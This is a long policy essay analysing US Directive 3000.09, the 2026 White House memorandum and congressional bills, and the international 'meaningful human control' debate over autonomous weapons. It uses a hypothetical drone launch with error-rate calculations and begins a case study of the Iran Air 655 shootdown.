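US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023, sets out how the American armed forces may design, approve and use autonomous weapons. Its rules cover the stage when engineers and procurement officials decide, for example, whether a drone has a radio link, usually long before any commander launches it. The directive's best-known phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Bills in Congress repeat those words, and some of the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies refer to the directive.

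### The design clause and the duty of care

Paragraph 1.2.a of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. The requirement binds the people who develop and buy the weapon, and they comply by delivering one that permits such judgment. Other paragraphs address whether commanders then exercise it.

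The directive's main duty on individuals is in paragraph 1.2.b, which covers anyone who authorises the use of the weapon, directs its use or operates it. They must act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. Most of this restates duties they already have. The 2023 version also incorporates the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI, the first of which requires personnel to "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care". So American policy does contain a duty to use one's judgement, at least where a weapon contains AI, but that principle applies to all the department's AI and is not specific to weapons.

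The directive is more specific about what should make judgement possible. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as anticipated against an enemy who adapts to it, and that it completes its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. Its controls must show operators its status and which actions are theirs and which the system will perform. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

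The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) was stricter in requiring testing to "ensure" these results, but looser in mentioning limits on time and not on area. "Sufficient confidence" is probably the more realistic standard, because no test programme can ensure how a weapon will behave in a war.

The directive does not cover some weapons, including cyber weapons and mines. It also applies only to the Department of Defense. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active role in armed drone operations abroad, and that no US policy covers autonomous weapons in policing or border control.

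### Which weapons need senior approval

The scrutiny a weapon gets depends largely on whether an operator or the weapon itself selects the target. The directive's glossary counts a weapon that selects its own targets as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, though it may track, rank and home in on them by itself.

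Under the glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. An operator who sees six tanks on a road and fires six missiles at them has therefore selected the targets. If the operator instead fires the missiles at whatever tanks may be in the next valley, the missiles select the targets.

Autonomous weapons generally need senior approval twice, once before formal development and again before the armed forces put them into operational use. Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff decide each time. At the first stage they verify, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to "non-targets". They also require test plans and a preliminary legal review. At the second stage they check whether tests and training have confirmed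 these points, and whether engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it acts in unintended ways.

The review applies to a type of weapon and isn't repeated for each launch. A modified weapon needs a new review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or the enemy's likely countermeasures, have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review if they have no autonomous mode. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack are also exempt if an operator supervises them and they target equipment. The 2012 version limited this defensive exemption to protecting crewed platforms and installations with people in them, and the 2023 version extended it to protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Weapons used for non-lethal attacks on equipment, such as jamming, are exempt too.

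Small changes to the launch of ten drones can move it from one category to another:

| Version of the launch | Category in the 2023 directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| The drones search the area for armoured vehicles, with no radio link | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| As above, but an operator has ten seconds to cancel each strike | Autonomous, and operator-supervised if ten seconds is enough to prevent unacceptable damage | Yes, twice, because the drones are attacking rather than defending |
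| An operator picks each vehicle on video before a drone dives on it | Semi-autonomous, if the drones have no autonomous mode | No |
| A commander picks one formation of ten tanks, and the drones can attack only what someone has picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The drones guard a staffed base against a swarm of incoming drones, with an operator supervising | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |

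Whether the fourth version counts as semi-autonomous depends on the tanks staying where they are. A missile that locks on after launch can qualify, but the crew must use tactics that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in view when its seeker switches on. It would be hard to claim that the crew had done this if the tanks had been on a busy road for half an hour.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The 2012 version excluded the legal review from this waiver, and the 2023 version dropped that exclusion. The change has limited effect because the waiver covers only the senior review and its checklist, and a separate paragraph still requires the military departments to have lawyers review any such weapon they acquire. The design clause also still applies after a waiver, but no senior official has to verify that the weapon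 satisfies it.

The Institute for Law & AI lists an "Autonomous Weapons Waiver Policy" among the notable AI provisions in the defence act for fiscal year 2026. This is probably the section that AGORA lists as *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, which amends the US Code to require notice of waivers.

### What Washington means by "appropriate"

Neither version of the directive defines "appropriate". In a working paper for the CCW talks in August 2018, the US government explained that the word is deliberately flexible because the right amount of human judgement differs between weapons, kinds of fighting and even functions of the same weapon. It added that a computer may perform some of those functions better than a person.

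The same paper explained why the United States prefers "judgment" to "control". An operator could control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise very little judgment, by reflexively approving each strike the computer recommends. Conversely, a commander can make a careful decision and use automation to carry it out. In the American view, the priority is that the weapon does what its commander and operator intend, and manual control may not help achieve that.

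This is a good argument against treating an approve button as a safeguard, because it shows that control is not enough without judgement. But a commander who releases a weapon nobody can recall is relying on judgement alone, and the argument doesn't show that this is enough. An officer who thought hard about a launch may learn something ten minutes later that would have changed the decision.

The directive does not require a person to approve each target, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that operates without that approval. Officials sometimes describe the directive differently. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that under the directive a human operator has "always been in the loop". "In the loop" usually means that a person approves each strike, and the phrase does not appear in the 2023 text. The official's statement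 is true if it means only that a person activates the weapon, but that is also true of a landmine.

Critics have complained about the vagueness for years. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the recognition that human judgement has value, but called the reissue a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 version. Arms Control Today noted that the new version still did not explain the phrase. One interviewee told Small Wars Journal (2026) that "ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems."

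The critics are right that the clause excludes very little by itself. It would be difficult to design a weapon that allowed no human judgement, since somebody has to decide to buy, load and deploy it. The word "appropriate" is flexible, but it can still support a strict rule if reviewers with authority apply it strictly, so the clause's effect depends largely on them.

### Whether review and testing are enough

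The department defends the directive by pointing to its procedures. When the department reissued the text in 2023, Breaking Defense reported the official position that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" but sets requirements for all of them. An official quoted by DoD ManTech called the update "a clarification, not a major change". Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, had already described the 2012 approach as very responsible. On this view, nobody needs to define "appropriate" in advance for every weapon, because senior officials will consider each new one along with its test results.

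A weapon's error rate probably matters more to people on the ground than the wording of a policy, and only testing can reveal that rate. The military also has to keep testing the weapon after it enters service and monitor for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests. It is fairly unusual for a military to require three of its most senior officials to review a weapon twice.

The directive gives no numerical limit for failures. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to the lowest possible level. An under secretary oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so a figure may exist elsewhere.

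Demonstrating a low error rate also takes a lot of testing. Suppose the reviewers wanted to know that fewer than 0.5% of a drone's strikes would hit civilian objects, which is about the rate that keeps the risk for a launch of ten below 5%. A drone whose true rate was exactly 0.5% would still get through 598 independent test runs without a mistake about one time in twenty, because

0.995^598 ≈ 0.05.

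So engineers would need roughly 600 runs with no errors to be 95% confident that the true rate was lower. That is feasible if the drones carry cameras rather than explosives. But, as with the drones' 5%, the result would hold only for the mix of traffic in the tests.

The procedures also need people to carry them out. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds. In October 2026 a congressional watchdog published a report on the department's AI projects, including weapons that recognise targets. According to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, officials acknowledged that such projects do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. Those guidelines are separate from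 the directive, but the directive relies on the department's AI principles. The admission therefore makes it harder to argue that procedure can replace a definition.

### The ten drones under the directive

The ten drones count as autonomous under the directive, so they would have needed senior approval before the commander received them, unless someone had waived that requirement. Once the drones are in service, the directive does not require the commander to ask Washington for approval before launching them.

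The launch probably satisfies the design clause, because the design allowed the commander to decide whether to use force and to set limits on the attack. The limits on time and area are the kind the directive requires, provided the drones stop when the time is up. Without a radio link the drones cannot get operator input, but the directive allows them to break off the attack instead. That option would not protect the ambulance, because a drone that mistakes it for an armoured vehicle registers an ordinary match and detects no error that would make it break off.

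The lack of a radio link is more of a problem under the AI principles, which apply if the drones use AI to recognise vehicles. The "Governable" principle calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", but without a radio link nobody can deactivate the drones after launch. The department could reply that the principle does not specify who must deactivate them, and that a drone could shut itself down when its sensor readings look abnormal. So the directive's firmest demand for control comes from a list of ethical principles and may not require a person to exercise that control.

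Under the 2012 version, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform could not begin selecting targets for itself if it lost communications. The Department of Defense left this rule out in 2023. The rule would not have stopped the ten drones, which are autonomous from the start. It would have prohibited drones that wait for an operator to pick each vehicle but select targets themselves when the enemy jams the signal. Under the 2023 text, a drone with that fallback has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior review and approval.

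Under the directive, the strike on the ambulance is an "unintended engagement", meaning force against something the commander or operator did not intend to target. Whether the commander is at fault depends on whether the launch showed appropriate care. Combatant commanders must also use these weapons consistently with their testing. If the testers had assumed light civilian traffic and the commander knew that families were fleeing through the area, the launch would be hard to defend under either requirement. Senior officers could discipline the commander, but the directive gives the families of the ambulance crew no claim.

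### The 2026 memoranda

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo to speed up the military's use of AI. Liang reports that the memo directs the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and that it implied a reassessment of earlier restraints. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment.

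The word "apparently" matters because later events suggest that the requirement survived. In June the White House ordered an update to Directive 3000.09, which would be unlikely if the policy had been abandoned, and the official who spoke to NOTUS that month treated it as in force. Human Rights Watch makes a stronger case when it argues that a rush to adopt AI conflicts with the directive's standards. Reviewers under orders to move quickly can approve more weapons even if the text stays the same.

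The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The new version must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's wider policy, which includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

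The memorandum does not contain the phrase "human judgment", but it requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as allowing people to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Taken literally, this is stricter than the directive's design clause. A launch of ten drones without a radio link would not meet it, because nobody could monitor or correct them. However, the definition covers every AI system in national security, including office software, and its drafters probably did not have this kind of launch in mind.

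The memorandum also makes commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable", but only for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. The relevant paragraph does not mention civilians in a war zone. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, observe that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

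In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the pace of the rewrite, warning that it could weaken testing and lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing people in an allied country so that the ally would restrict American bases or flights. He asked for answers by 26 June. Others wanted a narrower revision. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, called for an update to the definitions.

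The 90 days ended on 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline or had issued a new directive by early December. Meanwhile, it has been preparing to use many more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new command to start operating by October 2027, with a mission to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. A shorter review would then apply to far more weapons than the Pentagon had to consider when it wrote the 2012 directive.

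### Attempts to put the rule in statute

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a campaign group, told Congress in June that a rule on life and death should not depend on an undefined phrase that officials can change without a vote. Several senators introduced bills with different wording that month.

Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, uses "responsibility" to mean something much closer to control. It defines ultimate human responsibility as a commander's or operator's ability to understand the weapon's operational context, to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" its use of force, and to ensure that it complies with the law. The Pentagon's director of operational testing would have to certify that a weapon allows this before anyone could field it. The weapon would also have to record how it selected targets, which would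 help investigators after a strike like the one on the ambulance.

The bill then weakens the requirement considerably. Weapons must let people intervene, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer that left out the radio link could argue that intervention is not appropriate given the design it chose. A strict testing director might reject that argument, but the text does not rule it out.

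Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* combines all three ideas. For each engagement or class of engagements, the department would name a "designated commander" who is accountable for it and must exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over the use of force. But the bill defines the commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. Read literally, that could be a general on another continent, who could easily be held accountable for the ten drones but would have little control over them.

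Schiff's bill also revives the 2012 rule on lost communications and extends it to autonomous weapons. An uncrewed weapon that loses contact could select and engage only those individual targets, or classes of target, that an authorised operator had selected beforehand. The ten drones may satisfy this rule, because the commander selected a class, armoured vehicles. On a stricter reading, they could not attack the vehicles, because no one selected them individually. It is also debatable whether the rule applies to the drones at all, since they never had a radio link to lose.

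The most important proposal is in the Senate's draft of the annual defence authorisation act, which the Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. According to Liang, it draws mainly on a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and includes substantial parts of Kelly's. The department would have to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This goes beyond the directive's design clause, because personnel would have to exercise judgement as well as have weapons that allow it. The draft would also write the senior review into law and require weapons to allow supervision and include methods for intervention or termination. If the final act included those requirements without Kelly's qualifications, the ten drones would probably need a radio link.

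Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the draft as essentially banning lethal force by AI or autonomous technology "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS points out that the draft does not specify what that judgement would look like. Enacting the phrase would prevent a future defence secretary from deleting it, but the secretary would still have considerable freedom to interpret it.

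The House committee's version gives the Pentagon even more freedom, telling it to update its own policy and take many of the same issues into account. But according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the Pentagon would also need guidelines for AI that only supports or recommends decisions to use force. This matters because an officer who approves such recommendations by reflex is the kind of operator the US warned about in 2018.

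Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about another revision, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But he also thought Congress could make a difference by writing into law that humans have a central role in decisions about force. When Liang reported on the Senate draft in the summer, it was uncertain whether Congress would pass it.

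## The proposal for "meaningful human control"

Five months after the Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomous weapons, a small British organisation called Article 36 proposed a different test. It wanted international law to require "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The organisation takes its name from the article of Additional Protocol I that obliges states to check whether new weapons are lawful.

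### Where the phrase came from

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) is a commentary on British policy, which seemed contradictory. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor, had promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described letting a drone fire based on its own sensors, without human approval, as "only a small technical step". According to the note, this would be "entirely legal" if the drone's control system properly assessed the legal principles.

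Both statements could be true if "human control" meant only that a person had sent the drone out. Article 36 pointed out that somebody always sets some parameters for a mission, and argued that this is not enough. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude that reading.

The 2013 paper set three minimum requirements. First, the people who plan and operate an attack need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object was suggested as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects. Second, an operator must take a positive action to start the attack. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The third requirement makes responsibility part of control, so a government could not claim to control an attack for which nobody is accountable.

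For the experts' meeting in Geneva in May 2014, Article 36 (2014) described two cases that "meaningful human control" should exclude. One was a weapon that roams freely, killing people without reporting back to an operator. The other was a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a light comes on, with no other information. In 2018 the United States made much the same point about the button when it warned about operators who approve a computer's recommendations by reflex. Article 36 and the United States disagreed mainly about how far a weapon may roam.

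Most real weapons fall between those extremes. Sensor-fused weapons, for example, search a target area for a signal such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine and fire at the first match. The 2014 paper warned that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus might also match, and criticised manufacturers and armed forces for not publishing which civilian objects could set these weapons off. The commander controls these weapons by choosing the area and limiting the search time. If the area is small and fixed and the time is short, the commander can know what else is there.

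The paper's other example is Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile that can search for targets by radar. Its users can program it to accept targets only inside a chosen area. In Afghanistan, the rules of engagement also required a human to monitor the missile until impact, so it was given extra mechanisms for human oversight. The amount of supervision the same weapon needs can therefore vary from war to war.

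Article 36 (2016) turned these examples into a general rule. If two environments are equally complex, a larger area and a longer search make the weapon less predictable and so reduce human control. The rule applies only when the environments are similar, because a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small patch of land.

### Control over what

According to the Australian Army Research Centre, Germany, Austria, Switzerland, Norway and Croatia used an early meeting of experts to strongly back a rule that people must control each attack. But many people who adopted Article 36's phrase dropped the words "over individual attacks". In 2014 the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, warned that the shortened phrase could mean control over the weapon system, over its critical functions (mainly selecting and attacking targets), or over individual attacks.

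A requirement for meaningful human control would ban all autonomous weapons if it meant that a person had to control the selection of each target, because selecting targets without a person is what makes a weapon autonomous. If it meant that a person had to control the attack, some autonomous weapons could pass. Human Rights Watch (2016) described fully autonomous weapons as ones that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Michael Horowitz, who later led the revision of the American directive, and Paul Scharre noted in a primer for the think tank CNAS (2015) that some supporters of a ban had coined the phrase. Governments that wanted to keep these weapons had some reason to be wary of it.

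It is also unclear where one attack ends and the next begins. Article 36 accepts that a single attack may include several strikes on several objects, but fears that autonomy will broaden what counts as a single attack. If a week-long hunt across a province counted as one attack, a single legal assessment at the start would cover every strike in it, including strikes that would be unlawful on their own.

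The ICRC avoids this by counting a separate attack each time a weapon selects and engages a person or object, though all of these attacks begin when someone activates the weapon. On that view, the commander in the launch example starts ten attacks at once. This keeps each attack small, but it doesn't give the commander any more information about what each drone will find.

### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

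In June 2019 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC held a workshop to establish what control requires in practice. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, recommend combining three kinds of measure:

- **Limits on the weapon's use:** the types of target, the area, the time, the size of the effects, and some way to deactivate the weapon.
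- **Limits on the environment:** using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians out while it operates.
- **Human supervision:** someone who watches the weapon and can intervene.

The user should have reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects and be able to limit them as the law requires. The measures can partly make up for each other. A weapon that attacks only warships in an empty sea needs less supervision than one that attacks vehicles near a town. But Boulanin and colleagues thought the law seemed to require supervision "in all but the most static and predictable" environments.

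None of these measures is foolproof. Armies put fences and warning signs around minefields to keep people out, but mines still harmed civilians, and in 1997 states agreed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Supervision is also unreliable because people are bad at watching machines. If a system is usually right, its supervisors stop checking it. If it often raises false alarms, they may override it when it is right. Someone who has been sitting idle may also not understand an emergency in time to act. Being able to stop a weapon therefore gives an operator less control than it appears to.

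The ICRC (2021) formally called on 12 May 2021 for new, internationally agreed legal rules to limit autonomous weapons, which policy standards and good-practice guidance could supplement. It gave its legal reasoning in an October 2025 paper, updated in 2026. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those that target people. The treaty would restrict all other autonomous weapons by limiting their targets, duration, scale and area. They could operate only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and would need effective supervision with a way to intervene and deactivate them, or to make them destroy or neutralise themselves where necessary.

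The first ban follows from the idea of control. The ICRC compares using an unpredictable weapon to "blind firing", and argues that such a weapon is already unlawful because nobody can direct it at a specific military objective. The ICRC has in mind weapons that keep learning after activation, and complex swarms whose members interact in unforeseen ways. The ten drones do not obviously belong in this category, because the commander can estimate how often they make mistakes.

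The ban on targeting people has both a legal and an ethical basis. The legal concern is that a soldier may surrender or collapse wounded between launch and strike, and that no stored profile can cover every way people move and behave. The ethical objection is to reducing people to data points, and it would remain even if a commander had excellent control over the weapon, unless that control included a human decision about the particular person.

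The phrase is still in use. On 18 November 2026, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) called on states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Six days later, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, addressed the UN Security Council. In the title of the published speech, the ICRC (2026) declared that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

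### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to give the phrase a philosophical foundation. They thought policymakers and engineers needed a theory of control before they could derive rules or designs from the phrase. Scholars already disagreed about the basics. One held that NATO's existing procedures for planning attacks could preserve meaningful control, while others insisted that an operator must decide to start each attack shortly before it happens.

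They began with the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza on free will. According to Fischer and Ravizza, people have the control that moral responsibility requires, called *guidance control*, when an action comes from their own decision-making and that decision-making responds to reasons. In one of their examples, a driver turns right in a car with dual controls. The instructor would have forced the car right anyway, so the driver could not have made it go left. But the driver did the steering, and is responsible for the turn. So a person can have guidance control without being able to change the outcome.

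Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this to machines by proposing two necessary conditions. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. *Tracing* requires that the system's actions always be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use, who must also have understood what they were doing. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, a study of doctors' attitudes to AI, quotes the full wording, which refers to "a proper moral understanding".

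The commander of the ten drones wants to destroy armoured vehicles and to spare ambulances. A drone that matches only heat and shape responds to the first reason but not reliably to the second. If engineers added a camera that recognised the red cross on an ambulance and made the drone turn away, tracking would improve, even though nobody would be supervising the drone more closely. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that this kind of control depends less on a direct causal link between person and machine than on how closely the machine's behaviour follows the person's reasons.

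This gives engineers something to design for, but it also means that a weapon nobody can recall could count as under meaningful human control, as long as it tracks the right reasons and someone understood it. Article 36 would be unlikely to agree, since its 2016 paper calls the idea of programming legal judgement into a machine "an abrogation of human legal agency". Someone also has to choose which human reasons the weapon should track, because they can conflict. A commander's wish to finish quickly and a villager's interest in being left alone can require opposite behaviour.

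Tracing is hard to satisfy when the relevant knowledge is split between people. An engineer may know that the drone mistakenly attacks 1% of the civilian vehicles it meets, while the commander knows how many civilian vehicles are on the road. If they never talk, neither knows that 5% of the strikes will hit civilian vehicles. Perhaps nobody understood the attack, then, even though two people are to blame for it.

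### Whether responsibility requires control

The ICRC's legal paper leaves accountability aside and derives its limits from the rules on attack. Many supporters of meaningful human control also use a moral argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and had some way to prevent it.
2. When a weapon selects its own targets, people can foresee and prevent wrongful strikes only if they understand how it will behave and can limit what it does. In other words, they need control.
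3. So if nobody controls the weapon, nobody deserves blame for its wrongful strikes.
4. Somebody must always be responsible for a use of force.
5. Therefore somebody must control the weapon.

The first three steps restate the responsibility gap, and they are fairly convincing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. If a government simply declares someone responsible, the declaration will therefore be unfair to that person and hard to enforce in court.

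The argument has a problem at step 4, because "responsible" can mean something other than "deserving blame". As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge, some forms of civil liability require only a causal connection to the harm. A state can pay compensation for a strike that nobody could have foreseen. A government that is satisfied with this kind of responsibility can accept the first four steps and still reject the conclusion. The argument is valid only if step 4 is strengthened to require that some individual can fairly be blamed. That is a respectable moral view, but governments do not accept it merely by promising to keep "human responsibility".

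Step 2 is open to the usual military reply that a commander can prevent wrongful strikes by not launching, and so deserves blame for launching despite a known risk. The commander would have an excuse only if they could not have foreseen the danger. So the argument supports a requirement to understand the weapon and limit the risk before launch, but it does not show that anyone must be able to stop the weapon later.

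Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, go further and link accountability to the potential for timely intervention. On their account, someone must be able to act, and must be identifiable if they fail to. But they let "timely" mean anything from picoseconds to days, and accept that another machine might intervene. An automatic cut-off could therefore meet their requirement, which brings their version closer to limits set in advance.

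Even if the argument for meaningful human control is sound, control does not guarantee that anyone will be held responsible. The crew that attacked the hospital in Kunduz had close control of their aircraft's guns, but nobody faced criminal charges. Even with a rule that ensures control, a separate rule is still needed to establish who investigates and who is held responsible.

### Objections to the phrase

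Critics have called "meaningful human control" vague from the start. Article 36 replied in 2016 that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" are no clearer until states define the control they want. It preferred "meaningful" because the word is general and suggests something human rather than bureaucratic. This is a fair answer to governments that prefer "appropriate", but it doesn't make "meaningful" any less vague. The philosophical paper *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) still describes the concept as relatively vague and contested in law.

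The vagueness is also harmful while everyone waits for a definition. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, argues that armed forces have been settling what counts as enough control since the 1960s through the systems they build and use, such as air defences that leave an operator a few seconds to react. If states don't set a standard, that practice will become the standard. The SIPRI and ICRC measures show that a more specific rule is possible. The remaining dispute is mainly about how strict the limits should be, which Roff and Moyes expected to be settled politically.

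A more fundamental objection is that the law of armed conflict regulates the effects of attacks, not how much control people have. If a drone reliably attacks only tanks and spares civilians, it hardly matters legally whether a person was watching. The British doctrine note of 2011 assumed something like this, as did some of the experts in Stockholm, who thought better technology could in time reduce the need for user control.

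Supporters reply that the law also regulates how people decide. The duties to verify a target and to call off an attack apply to people, "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A machine can match a heat pattern, but it does not apply the law, and proportionality requires someone to weigh civilian lives against military advantage. It follows that a person must assess each attack, but not that the person must be able to intervene afterwards. The ICRC itself holds that with an autonomous weapon the assessment has to happen before activation. Article 36 conceded in 2013 that existing law does not explicitly require meaningful human control, and therefore wanted a new rule. In practice, the two camps in Stockholm were closer than their theories suggest, since both accepted that users need all three kinds of measure to some degree.

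Finally, human control might lead to more deaths. A ship's crew cannot aim at an incoming missile in the few seconds available, and a city under rocket fire is safer if its defences react automatically. A rule that required a person to approve every shot would leave civilians less protected.

For these systems there is a good reply, because control need not mean approving every shot. They fire at missiles and rockets, which are military by nature and have nobody inside. Their users warn ships and aircraft to stay away, and an operator can switch the system off. Boulanin and colleagues note that even a strict ethical view that requires a human to reason about every use of force could perhaps make an exception for such targets. But these defences have still shot down airliners and friendly aircraft while people were supervising them, so supervision does not reliably prevent such mistakes.

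The objection is harder to answer for weapons that attack vehicles with people inside. Suppose the drones' error rate is 5%, and a tired operator who can overrule them raises it to 7% by cancelling correct strikes and redirecting drones to wrong targets. Someone who judges a rule by its results should then prefer the drones alone. Defenders of supervision can say that a person may show mercy where the law would allow killing, and that people at risk are owed a human decision. But they would have to admit that human supervision leads to more deaths in this case. Nobody has good enough figures to say how common such cases are.

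### The ten drones with limits and with a supervisor

The original launch satisfies two of Article 36's three requirements, because the commander took a positive action and can be held accountable. The third, information, is more doubtful because the commander does not know which vehicles the drones will find. If a civilian vehicle enters the area every two minutes, about 15 vehicles that the commander could not have seen at launch will have arrived by the end of the half hour. Cutting the time to ten minutes reduces the number to about five.

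Suppose first that control means *limits set in advance*. The commander has already limited the area, the time, the number of drones and the type of target, but has not controlled the environment. Before the launch there are five civilian vehicles for every armoured one. If troops close the roads and the ratio falls to one to one, the share of wrong strikes falls from 5% to about 1%, since 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.95) ≈ 0.01. The chance of at least one wrong strike in ten falls from 40% to about 10%.

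These limits protect ordinary traffic much better than they protect medical crews. The commander can hardly close the roads to ambulances, which will come because of the first strikes. A shorter mission would help protect the crews, as would drones that recognise ambulances.

Now suppose that control means *live supervision*, with one operator who sees ten seconds of video before each strike and can cancel it. If the ten strikes come at random moments in the half hour, the chance that no two of the videos overlap is

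(1 − 9 × 10 / 1,800)^10 = 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60.

So there is a 40% chance that the operator will at some point have to judge two strikes at once. The risk of a wrong strike is also 40%, but only by coincidence. The chance of two strikes at once would be higher if the armoured vehicles were travelling together, because several drones would then find targets at the same time.

If the operator still catches half of the wrong strikes, and a cancelled drone attacks nothing else, the risk per drone falls to 2.5%.

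| Version of the launch | Risk of a wrong strike per drone | Chance of at least one wrong strike |
|---|---|---|
| Original launch | 5% | 40% |
| Operator catches half of the wrong strikes | 2.5% | 22% |
| Closed roads, no operator | 1% | 10% |
| Closed roads and operator | 0.5% | 5% |

With these invented numbers, closing the roads helps more than adding an operator, but a better operator or a busier area could reverse that result. An operator can also respond to things that nobody planned for, such as an ambulance or a crew climbing out of a tank with their hands up, and the table does not include this advantage.

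The ICRC's proposed treaty would not allow the original launch, because civilians are present and nobody can intervene. Closing most of the roads and adding an operator would still not be enough, because some civilian vehicles would remain. Article 36's test is less definite. It would probably allow a short attack on a formation that the commander had just observed, but a half-hour search across four square kilometres looks more like several attacks, each needing its own assessment.

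Live supervision also depends on a radio link, which the enemy can jam. If the drones carry on without the link, the operator loses control and only the limits on area, time and targets remain. If they break off the attack, the enemy can defeat it by jamming, so armed forces have a strong reason to build drones that carry on.

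## Air defence shootdowns and drone strikes in Ukraine

Air defence crews have supervised highly automated weapons for decades, usually with the power to hold fire, but some have shot down airliners and friendly aircraft. Investigators have reconstructed several of these mistakes in detail, which makes them good evidence of how much live supervision achieves. The public knows far less about drones that attack without supervision, and most of what it knows comes from manufacturers or one side in a war.

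### Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, used radar and computers to track many aircraft and vessels at once. It tracked the airliner accurately but could not identify the type of aircraft. The crew had to do that, and Captain William Rogers decided to fire.

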